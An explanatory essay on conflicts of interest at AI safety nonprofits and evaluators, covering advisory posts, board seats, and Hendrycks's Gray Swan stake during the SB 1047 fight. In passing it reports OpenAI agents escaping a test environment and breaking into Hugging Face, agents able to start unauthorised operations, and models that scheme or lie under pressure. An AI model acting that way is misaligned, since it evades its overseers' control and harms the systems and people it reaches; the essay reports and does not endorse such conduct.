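# Conflicts of interest in AI safety nonprofits: advisory posts, equity, and what disclosure, divestment and separation achieve

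## What counts as a conflict of interest, and who is involved

AI safety nonprofits study the dangers of advanced AI systems, test those systems, or campaign for laws to govern them. Many have ties to the companies they judge. A group that tests a new model usually depends on the model's developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, for access. The group's staff may have worked for that developer, and its advisers or donors may own shares in it. Some groups also have ties to companies that sell testing and security services, which would gain customers if the law required developers to buy those services. These ties affect how far the public, and increasingly governments, can rely on what the groups report and recommend. Medicine and accountancy have dealt with the same problem for much longer, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

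### The definition

Research ethics takes its usual definition of a conflict of interest from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report by a US Institute of Medicine committee, defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or action regarding a primary interest. The committee drew on the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), and the US Office of Research Integrity repeats the committee's wording in its casebook for researchers. Rodwin's *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, however, argues that law and public policy had agreed on the concept's meaning long before.

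The primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve. For a doctor, it is the patient's welfare. For an evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices, it is a true account of what the models can do and how well the developer controls them. METR, a prominent nonprofit evaluator, calls accurate and impartial assessment its highest priority. Campaigning groups fit this definition less neatly, since nobody expects a campaigner to be neutral. But the public can fairly expect that a safety group backs a bill because it thinks the bill will make people safer, and that it would still back the bill if nobody at the group owned shares in a company that the bill would enrich.

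Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, even desirable, and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest when someone makes a decision. A conflict of interest is a situation where this is likely enough to worry about, even if it never happens.

A conflict of interest is not misconduct. The National Academies committee called it a judgement about the situation, not about the person, and MIT (2025) likewise tells its researchers that a conflict implies no wrongdoing. If a shareholding distorts a result, that is a separate offence, such as scientific misconduct, with its own procedures.

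People accused of a conflict often reply that money would never sway them. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Another common reply is that critics should judge the work and ignore the finances. The committee answered that most people affected by a decision cannot judge its quality, that experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done, and that many decisions are close calls settled by trust in whoever makes them. This second answer is especially strong for AI evaluation, because a reader can sometimes repeat a published experiment but can hardly ever repeat a test that used an unreleased model and confidential documents. The committee's reasoning also protects the accused, since showing that an evaluator has a conflict does not establish whether its findings are wrong.

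### Kinds and degrees

The committee advised against separating actual conflicts from apparent ones, as many policies do. It reasoned that every conflict is a matter of appearances, because people who cannot see motives can judge only by the circumstances. A separate category for apparent conflicts also invites accusations over things that look "suspicious only to uninformed people or predisposed reporters". MIT's policy nevertheless keeps the category. IESBA (2025), the international code of ethics for accountants, has a more workable version. It divides independence into independence of mind, a state of mind free of compromising influences, and independence in appearance, which depends on what a reasonable and informed third party would likely conclude after weighing the relevant facts. This third party is assumed to understand the field, so a suspicion that closer examination would dispel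 does not count. The practical distinction is therefore between a conflict, which outsiders can establish from facts such as a shareholding, and bias, which they seldom can.

Rules concentrate on financial interests, which the committee considered easier to identify and count than ambition or friendship, but not more corrupting. One of the strongest interests in AI safety, early access to new models, is hard to value in money. An evaluator without it has much less to publish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quoted a METR disclosure that its work with nonpublic models, together with free use of the companies' products, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

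Strong beliefs about AI are harder to classify. Many people join safety organisations because they already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that belief can bias how they interpret ambiguous results. IESBA's code deals with this separately, under confirmation bias, which seems right. A rule that treated strong views on AI as a conflict of interest would disqualify most people who know the subject, including optimists. The committee also set aside what it called conflicts of obligation, in which two legitimate duties collide. An evaluator who has promised confidentiality and then finds a danger the public ought to hear about has such a conflict, even with no personal stake in the outcome.

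Conflicts can also belong to a person or to an institution. An analyst's shares are a personal conflict, while an organisation's contract with a developer is an institutional one that affects the work even of staff with no financial interest of their own. The committee generally worried more about payments that raise an individual's income than about payments to an institution that oversees how the money is spent. Personal conflicts are easier to handle, though, because someone else can take over the work. The evaluator Apollo Research states in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation. When the whole institution has the conflict, it has no one to reassign the work to, but it can end the relationship, add safeguards or decline the work.

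The consulting firm Accenture is an awkward case. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company. Another part of Accenture already had a partnership with Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's products. NPR found no mention of the overlap in either company's press release. Accenture referred NPR to those releases, and Anthropic did not respond.

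Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies committee judged by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm that could follow. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion over the decision. Equity in a small biotechnology company ranks high because one clinical trial can sharply raise or wipe out its value. A seat on a scientific advisory board ranks above a speaking fee because it ties the adviser to the company over time. Seriousness depends on what is at stake, how many people are affected, and whether anyone independent checks the decision.

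AI evaluators have wide discretion, which leaves room for improper influence. The committee observed that standard methods reduce that room, but AI evaluators have few such methods. Evaluators who spoke to NPR said that no standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports include. An evaluator chooses which tasks to set, how hard to push the model, and how to word an ambiguous result, and outsiders would struggle to detect a slight bias in any of those choices.

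### Five threats to independence

Severity is a guide to how much to worry about a conflict, but the accountants' code from IESBA is more useful for understanding how judgement might go wrong. It sorts threats to an accountant's judgement into five categories and uses the same five for independence. These categories apply to AI evaluation with little change.

| Threat | What could go wrong | An example from AI evaluation |
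|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the evaluator's judgement | An analyst tests a model while holding shares in its developer |
| Self-review | The evaluator fails to examine properly its own or its colleagues' earlier work | A firm rates a monitoring system that its own product team sold to the developer |
| Advocacy | The evaluator promotes a client's position so far that its objectivity suffers | An evaluator defends a developer's safety record to legislators, then assesses that record |
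| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the evaluator too sympathetic or too accepting | After a year in a developer's offices, an evaluator takes an engineer's assurance on trust |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the evaluator from acting objectively | An evaluator softens a finding for fear of losing access to the next model |

One circumstance can create several threats at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with such companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as how hard it resisted the removal of material. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible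 nor particularly relevant. Either familiarity or fear of losing the companies' cooperation could produce that kind of restraint.

METR added that it stands by its conclusions. The main one was that the agents plausibly had what they needed to start small unauthorised operations, though not highly robust ones, an unflattering finding. The admission is good evidence that the relationship shaped the process, but much weaker evidence that it changed the result. Readers cannot settle that question without seeing the omitted claims.

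Self-review can arise even when an organization has sold nothing. METR prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. When METR assesses how well such a policy works, it is partly reviewing its own idea. Few people outside METR would be as well qualified to do the assessment, a common problem in young fields.

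### The parties

The developers are by far the largest party. Among the evaluators, METR is funded by donations and has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, uses philanthropic money to build tools for examining AI models and also works on evaluation standards. Apollo Research specialises in whether models scheme, that is, covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. It used to be a nonprofit, but in January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and that it had taken money from investors to build products for monitoring AI agents. Apollo argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the demand for its work, and it reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders. The change makes Apollo both an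 evaluator and a vendor. If a developer bought Apollo's monitor and then asked Apollo to judge how well the developer monitors its agents, there would be a clear self-review threat because Apollo would be assessing its own product.

Advocacy groups try to change policy. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, does research and, through an affiliated action fund, supports legislation. Vendors sell to the developers. Gray Swan offers security testing and protective software for AI models, and Irregular tests how well models can attack computer systems and withstand attack. Funders support the nonprofits. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the research nonprofit's principal supporters, including the foundations Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum,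 the developers' industry body. Developers' money can therefore reach a safety nonprofit without a contract between them.

### Why the question grew in 2026

The independence of evaluators mattered mainly to specialists until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit outside evaluators to his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea, and a voluntary White House accord encouraged others to follow. By mid-October a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz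 (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall short of what Altman had promised.

Governments rely on the same small organisations. NAAIMES (2026), a network through which nine countries and the European Union develop methods for measuring advanced AI, described third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office, and California has created a registry of AI auditors.

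METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, CNBC reported, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Donations on that scale reduce dependence on developers' fees, but they do not address the concern, which experts raised in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

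### Two directions of bias

Most discussion of evaluators' independence assumes that conflicts make people lenient. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list ties that could soften an assessment, including reliance on one developer's contracts, shares in that developer, and the prospect of a job there later. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and, according to them, ignored signs of fraud. A shareholder in an AI developer has a similar reason to hope that the tests go well, because a bad result could delay a product or bring in a regulator. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate.

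A stake in an audit vendor gains value if the law compels AI developers to buy audits, so its owner has a reason to favour strict rules and perhaps to describe the danger from AI in ways that make them seem necessary. A ban on owning shares in developers would not cover this stake.

A company that sells AI evaluations gains when the law requires developers to buy them, but it does not obviously gain from judging those paying customers harshly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom and wants government to license evaluators, told CNBC that without official oversight evaluators could come to depend on developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". An owner of such a company could therefore have reason both to lobby for tough laws and to apply them leniently. Similarly, a stake in a developer does not automatically mean opposition to rules, since Anthropic and OpenAI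 both endorsed California's two bills on independent verification.

One organisation can face both pulls. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for outside audits of developers, has taken money from the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, and from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. An AI insurer would plausibly benefit if audits became routine. The employees may well hold shares that a severe audit could hurt, yet they gave money to a group that campaigns for audits. The institute's founder, Miles Brundage, describes them as people "who would like to see more accountability", but METR still refuses such gifts. The two pulls may not cancel out, since nobody knows the size of either.

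## Advisory posts and board seats at AI developers

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023 for $1 a year. In November 2024 he took a second post, for $12 a year, at Scale AI, a company that labels the data developers use to train their models. He says he has no equity in either company. Pay this small is unlikely to affect his professional judgement, so his case is useful for examining how much of a conflict of interest remains without a financial incentive.

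### What an adviser gives and receives

A developer gets expertise and time from an adviser, and it can also benefit from the adviser's reputation. When xAI launched in July 2023, its website listed Hendrycks as an adviser and gave his position at the Center, as Fortune (2023) reported. Two months earlier, the Center had published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which more than 500 academics and industry leaders had signed. xAI had no safety record yet, so its association with the Center could make it more credible on safety.

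In *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, Goldman (2024) wrote that the appointment gave Scale someone with connections throughout the industry, and that his closeness to Musk might help the company's relations with the incoming Trump administration. This was the reporter's interpretation, not Scale's account. But a company can benefit from an adviser's connections and reputation even if it ignores all of his advice, which is a good reason to be wary of these posts.

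In return, the adviser learns things that outsiders cannot, such as how the company tests models before release, and may be able to change a decision. The post also gives the adviser credibility with legislators and journalists, who like to hear from people who have worked with a developer. But advisers normally accept a duty of confidentiality, so they may be unable to share the most useful things they learn.

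Token pay removes most of the self-interest threat to independence, but leaves the threats of self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. If xAI adopts a safety measure that Hendrycks suggested, his Center cannot assess xAI's safety programme without reviewing its own director's advice. When critics attack the company, the adviser is an obvious person to answer them and can become its advocate. The adviser also grows more familiar with the company at every meeting. An adviser who values the access can be intimidated without an explicit threat, because the company can usually end the arrangement whenever it likes.

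### Hendrycks at xAI and Scale

In the spring of 2023, according to Time, the Center responded in its newsletter to reports of a new Musk company, warning that it would probably intensify competition between developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company intended to approach safety, and that exchange led to his recruitment. He did not meet Musk until late in the process.

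He told the magazine that the warning still stood and that he considered competitive pressure the largest risk factor. He said he joined anyway because Musk's resources would make xAI a leading developer with or without him, and he would rather advise it on safety. He said he took $1 and no shares to avoid conflicts of interest.

This argument is reasonable, but it supports giving advice more than it supports appearing on the company's website. Hendrycks could have advised xAI without publicly associating the Center with the company. But keeping the arrangement private would have hidden the tie, which is worse in another way. It is hard for an adviser to disclose a post without also making the company look good for choosing him.

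The Scale post formalised an existing relationship. Hendrycks said that he and the company had spent the previous year collaborating on research and evaluating models' safety and capabilities. One result was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions released in January 2025. xAI and other developers have cited it when promoting new models. Scale's customers include the developers whose models such tests rank. The Center would therefore have had an institutional tie to a supplier of those developers even if Hendrycks had turned down the post and the $12.

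xAI's release of its Grok 4 model in July 2025 put the advisory post under more strain. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "reckless" to launch the model without documentation of safety testing, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own, but said that they at least tested their models before release and recorded the findings, whereas xAI did not. A researcher at OpenAI made similar criticisms. Both men worked for xAI's competitors, so they had conflicts too.

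Hendrycks replied publicly that xAI had carried out "dangerous capability evaluations", which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm. TechCrunch noted that the company had not published the results. Steven Adler, who once led safety teams at OpenAI and now works independently, objected to this, saying that governments and the public deserved to know how companies were handling the risks.

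Hendrycks's reply was useful because only someone with inside knowledge could have corrected the claim that xAI had done no testing. But it also defended the company, and readers had to take it on trust. If he had a duty of confidentiality, he could confirm that the tests existed but could not show whether they were any good. The episode is equally consistent with an honest adviser correcting an error and with the advocacy threat.

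Hendrycks's work may have influenced xAI. The company's risk management framework of August 2025 relies partly on MASK, a test that the Center built with Scale to measure how often a model lies under pressure. Under the framework, xAI can release a model only if its dishonesty rate on this test is below 50%. Safety advocates want developers to commit in writing to some limit on lying, but a model could lie almost half the time and still meet this one. Outsiders do not know whether Hendrycks proposed that limit, argued for a stricter one or had no part in it. MASK is also freely available, so xAI could have adopted it without an adviser.

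In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center published a statement against the company, a competitor of xAI. The statement was headed "MisAnthropic", and its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while retreating from earlier commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* listed Babuschkin, by then known as an xAI co-founder, among the signatories. The Center's president, Devin Kim, had come from xAI five months earlier.

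The statement has a plausible explanation that does not involve these links, although they invite suspicion. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Hendrycks argued that a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier promises. This criticism applies to Anthropic more than to most developers, because Anthropic had built its reputation on safety and had dropped a pledge to pause development. The signatories also described Anthropic's rivals as racing towards the same dangerous technology. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who have no obvious reason to help xAI.

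A fair comparison would be how the Center treated xAI in similar circumstances. SpaceX acquired xAI and then prepared its own share sale, and a group that included former AI company staff wrote to investors about what it considered xAI's poor safety record. According to a report carried by Encode AI, one co-author of the letter was Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that Adler founded with Page Hedley, another former OpenAI employee. A safety group does not have to criticise every company equally, but when it singles out one developer just before a share sale, readers need to know whether its director still advises a competitor.

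It is unclear whether Hendrycks still advises xAI. SCAI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), a contributor page from April of that year, described him as xAI's safety adviser, still on $1 a year and without equity, and press reports gave him the same title during the Grok 4 dispute in July. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) introduced him only as the Center's executive director. An announcement about hiring someone from xAI might have been expected to mention the post, but the omission does not prove that he had given it up. It is also unclear whether he still holds his post at Scale, which would have a different significance now because Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025.

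### Why a board seat is a stronger tie

Unlike an adviser, who makes recommendations, a director has a vote on a board that can dismiss the chief executive and approve or refuse large transactions. A director's influence therefore does not depend on anyone's willingness to listen.

Directors also owe the organisation a legal duty of loyalty, whereas an adviser usually owes only what the contract specifies. In American corporate law, directors must act in good faith, put the organisation's interests ahead of their own and those of any other body they serve, and not use its confidential information for someone else's benefit. Someone who runs a safety nonprofit and joins a developer's board can therefore have conflicting obligations, for example after learning at a board meeting of a weakness in the developer's safeguards that the nonprofit would want to publish.

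How severe that conflict is depends on the kind of organisation. Directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its charitable mission, and OpenAI's nonprofit board is supposed to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, so a director there can oppose a profitable product in good faith. In a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm use, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The duty of loyalty gives management a respectable argument for asking directors to keep criticism internal, although it does not require them to speak for management.

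In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The foundation said publicly that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI and not simply from the money. Karnofsky and another director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

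In this case the money went from the nonprofit to the developer, the opposite of the usual worry, but it still created conflicts. Karnofsky had backed OpenAI with $30 million, which gave him a reason to keep believing that OpenAI deserved it, a form of self-review. Open Philanthropy was also becoming one of the largest funders of AI safety research, so many of OpenAI's potential critics relied for money on a foundation whose head owed OpenAI a duty of loyalty.

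Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Without the board's minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether he influenced OpenAI's decisions as a director. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which a sceptic could see as a safety-minded director's failure to prevent a commercial turn. But OpenAI also kept the new arm under the nonprofit's control and capped its investors' returns, which a defender could credit partly to him.

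Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared some of OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to the New York Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained to her that the paper could hurt the company while regulators were investigating it. Toner defended it as academic work. Altman had some reason to complain, since Toner was a director, but such pressure would lead many people to write a milder paper next time.

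The following month Toner and three other directors voted to remove Altman. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, he returned within days, and Toner left the board. She later said the directors had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Her experience weakens the claim that a board seat guarantees early warning, and it shows that directors may be unable to enforce even their most drastic decision.

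Paul Christiano's case bears more directly on evaluators' conflicts of interest. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In September 2023 Anthropic named him among the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could elect some of the company's directors and eventually most of them. That summer, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* had described the plan as giving control of the board to experts whose financial benefit from Anthropic's success would be limited. The Trust can still elect a majority now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly.

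Trustees serve the Trust's stated purpose rather than Anthropic's shareholders, and they do not sit on the company's board. Christiano's loyalties were therefore less divided than a company director's would have been. But for a few months he led an organisation whose staff tested Anthropic's models while he had a say in who would govern the company. That creates familiarity and self-review threats even if he never discussed a test result with Anthropic. The Center announced in the same month that the evaluations team would become independent, and in December the team took the name METR. The separation ended his authority over the evaluators, but he still knew them. He left the Trust in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

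In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI has said can delay the release of a model. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of the commercial arm, according to Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Two months later OpenAI signed its agreement with METR. Christiano therefore helps oversee safety at OpenAI and founded the organisation from which METR, one of its outside evaluators, grew. METR's staff may find it harder to tell him that his committee has missed something than to tell a director they don't know.

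### Influence, endorsement and silence

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it acted as the situation required, and he hoped to provide expertise at a critical moment.

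His argument, like Hendrycks's, depends on what would happen otherwise. He reasons that the company will build powerful AI with or without the adviser, so a well-informed person inside can only help. This holds if the company listens, or if the person has enough power to make it listen. It also assumes that the post would otherwise stay empty or go to someone worse, when the person might have done more good as an outside critic. If the company does not listen, it still benefits from the adviser's reputation.

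Christiano tried to withhold that benefit. He wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI’s safety practices in particular", and that the world should judge developers by externally verifiable behaviour. The disclaimer is more than most appointees offer, but he cannot control how others interpret his presence. It also shows how hard it is to detect self-censorship. He was blunt about the industry, including OpenAI, but declined to assess OpenAI's own practices. Readers cannot tell from his statement whether he had not yet seen enough to do so or was reluctant to criticise the company as a new director.

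The case for early warning has a similar weakness. A director or adviser may learn of a danger months before the public does, but confidentiality limits what they can do about it. They can press the company to act, and a director can vote. If that fails, they can resign, though this warns almost nobody unless they explain why. A resignation with reasons is a credible warning because the person gives something up to make it. Christiano's statement did not include any conditions under which he would leave. Publishing some would make it easier to interpret his staying.

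A dated record of what the insider recommended and what the company then did would be better evidence of influence, even if it came out years later. The most persuasive entries would be sacrifices that the company had first resisted, such as delaying a release. xAI's use of MASK is much weaker evidence, because adopting a free test with a generous pass mark requires little sacrifice.

A researcher could look for self-censorship by comparing what an adviser said before, during and after the post about the same failing at several companies, such as launching a model without a safety report. Hendrycks's record contains too few comments for this comparison. He criticised the prospect of Musk's venture before joining, repeated that criticism afterwards, and defended xAI on a point of fact two years later. People also tend to join companies they already think well of, so a mild comment may reflect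 the opinion that led them to accept the post rather than self-censorship. The adviser's contract would help in interpreting silence, which is more likely to be a choice if the contract allows public criticism of the company.

So far, the endorsement a company gets from these roles is much better documented than the influence their holders have on it. xAI put Hendrycks's name on its website on its first day, but his effect on its decisions is still mostly conjecture. This is a stronger objection to advisory posts than to board seats. A board seat creates the deeper conflict of interest, especially for someone who also runs an evaluator or a campaign, but it at least comes with a vote. An adviser can lend a company much the same credibility without having any power to stop its decisions.

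## Equity in a firm that mandatory audits would benefit: Gray Swan and SB 1047

Hendrycks had a financial stake in Gray Swan, a security company he helped found, whereas he advised xAI and Scale AI without holding shares in either. His organisation was promoting SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire outside auditors every year. Critics alleged that he was campaigning for a law that would bring his own company customers, and in July 2024 he agreed to give up his stake.

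### From sponsorship to veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, announced in mid-2023 that he wanted to legislate on AI safety. He then asked several groups to help him work out the details, according to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's lobbying arm. Calvin gave this account on a podcast, which was quoted by Pirate Wires, an online technology and politics publication. The Action Fund became one of the bill's three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help develop a bill and campaign for it. The others were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. Calvin said that the sponsors gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Pirate Wires claimed that the Action Fund effectively wrote the bill, and Goldman later credited Hendrycks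 with a big role in drafting it.

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Hendrycks explained and defended it online, and on 2 July he testified for it before the Assembly's Judiciary Committee. Gray Swan had not yet publicly announced its existence.

Gray Swan launched two weeks later, on 16 July. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2024) described itself as an AI safety and security company whose leaders included two academics from Carnegie Mellon University and "two founders of the Center for AI Safety". It offered Shade, which automatically and continually tested a customer's AI system for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model modified to resist attempts to make it misbehave. Cygnet was partly meant to show other developers what Gray Swan could do for their models.

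Critics noticed the connection within a day, and Hendrycks was replying to them by the Wednesday. Gorrell (2024) made the fullest version of the charge in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, published by Pirate Wires. One copy of the article, from Pirate Wires (2024), is dated 19 July 2024, the Friday of launch week. Another is dated 19 June, which must be a mistake, because Gorrell wrote that Gray Swan had launched "on Tuesday".

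On 25 July, six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) published a statement on SB 1047. The company took no position on the bill and said, "We are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company". It added that Hendrycks had decided to divest his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and would continue as an unpaid adviser without equity. Whether he had a conflict is a separate question from whether divesting resolved it.

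The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

Sources describe Hendrycks's role at Gray Swan in three different ways. According to Pirate Wires, the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor" at the time of the launch. He called himself an adviser in his replies to critics, as did Gray Swan in its statement, although the title referred to "Our Founding Team". Goldman called him an investor. The leadership list on Gray Swan's current website, *Research-First AI Security*, names only Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, the two Carnegie Mellon academics, as co-founders.

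"Co-founder" is the most informative of these titles for July 2024, because founders usually own a substantial part of a young company, while advisers often own little or nothing. "Investor" suggests that Hendrycks put in money, which neither he nor Gray Swan has confirmed. The title does not affect whether he had a conflict, though, because Gray Swan acknowledged that he had a financial stake.

### What the audit clause required

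The audit requirement changed considerably during 2024. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that, from 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model that the bill covered. The committee's analysis for that hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists mandatory audits among its own amendments. This counts against the suggestion that Hendrycks's organisation put the requirement into the bill to help his company, but does not rule it out, because a sponsor can suggest an amendment to a committee.

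The official summary of the 3 July version, which Plural reproduces on its bill-tracking site, describes a yearly audit, starting on 1 January 2028, in which an independent third party would check whether the developer had complied with the bill. This version was under discussion when Gray Swan launched and when Hendrycks agreed to divest. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists no further amendments until 19 August.

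The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), brought the first audits forward by two years, to 1 January 2026. Auditors would have had to report on the developer's compliance measures, any breaches they found, and the developer's internal controls. The developer would have published a redacted report, and the state's attorney general could have requested the full version. The August amendments also replaced optional guidance for auditors with binding rules, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and let the attorney general seek civil penalties from auditors who knowingly misreported.

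An earlier start to mandatory audits would have made a stake in an audit company more valuable. But Hendrycks had already announced that he was giving up his shares, so the final text doesn't show what he stood to gain in July. At that point the first mandatory audit was more than three years away, a long time for a company that had just released its first products.

### From the clause to the company

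For Hendrycks to profit as Pirate Wires described, the law had to create demand for audits, some of that demand had to reach Gray Swan, and the extra sales had to raise the value of his stake.

SB 1047 would have created a market for audits by requiring developers to buy them every year, but that market would have been smaller than it may appear. The bill covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as many as any existing model, by the committee's estimate. At first, only a handful of companies would have been customers, though they were rich and might have paid a great deal for each audit.

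The argument is weakest at the second step. Hendrycks replied to critics that the bill called for audits like those the accounting firm PwC performs, where the question is "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", rather than audits of whether the testing was good enough. He also said that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer the audits the bill required, and that he was not involved in any such work there or elsewhere.

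His distinction is only partly right. Much of the audit would have involved checking whether a developer had followed its own written safety plan. But according to the June analysis, that plan had to identify tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The final text required reasonable care in testing and appropriate safeguards. An auditor would struggle to certify compliance with such requirements without judging whether the tests were adequate. That judgment would take technical knowledge of the kind Gray Swan had, even if an accounting firm signed the report.

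Pirate Wires gave a different reply to Hendrycks, arguing that Gray Swan could profit without auditing anyone because an auditor like PwC would need data about the model, and a tool like Shade could collect it. This is a better argument than the claim that the company would sell audits, and the bill's other provisions strengthen it. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. Shade was a testing product, and Cygnet advertised the company's skill at building safeguards. These duties were much closer to Gray Swan's business than the audit clause, and they would have applied before the first audits were due.

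Gray Swan's claim that its business model was "independent from the provisions of the bill" was too strong, because a law that obliges companies to test their products is likely to help a company that sells testing. It is less clear how much the law would have helped. The Assembly committee observed that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to carry out. If that was true, the law would mostly have required developers to keep buying the testing they already bought. New business would have come from developers that had been doing less than they claimed, or that replaced their own tests with a supplier's because those would look better to an auditor.

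The bill could also have cost Gray Swan sales, because OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it. By October 2024, Gray Swan's *Latest News* page listed OpenAI among the companies whose models Gray Swan was helping to secure. A supplier has little to gain from annoying its largest potential customers, which may be one reason Gray Swan was so explicit about having no position.

### What Gray Swan has sold since

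The company's later history supports its main claim. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's own funding announcement, reported that it had raised $40 million from investors and had more than 20 customers. Its products, none of which is a compliance audit, were Shade; Cygnal, a monitoring system that blocks dangerous behaviour while a model is in use; and Arena, a competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models.

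Gray Swan thus built a growing business without SB 1047. It did not depend on the bill, though the bill might still have helped it. Nobody can know what the company would have offered developers who had an audit due in January 2026. The announcement also cited tightening regulation around the world as one reason unsecured AI was becoming more expensive for businesses. Vendors often make such claims, but this one at least suggests that the company expects regulation to help sales.

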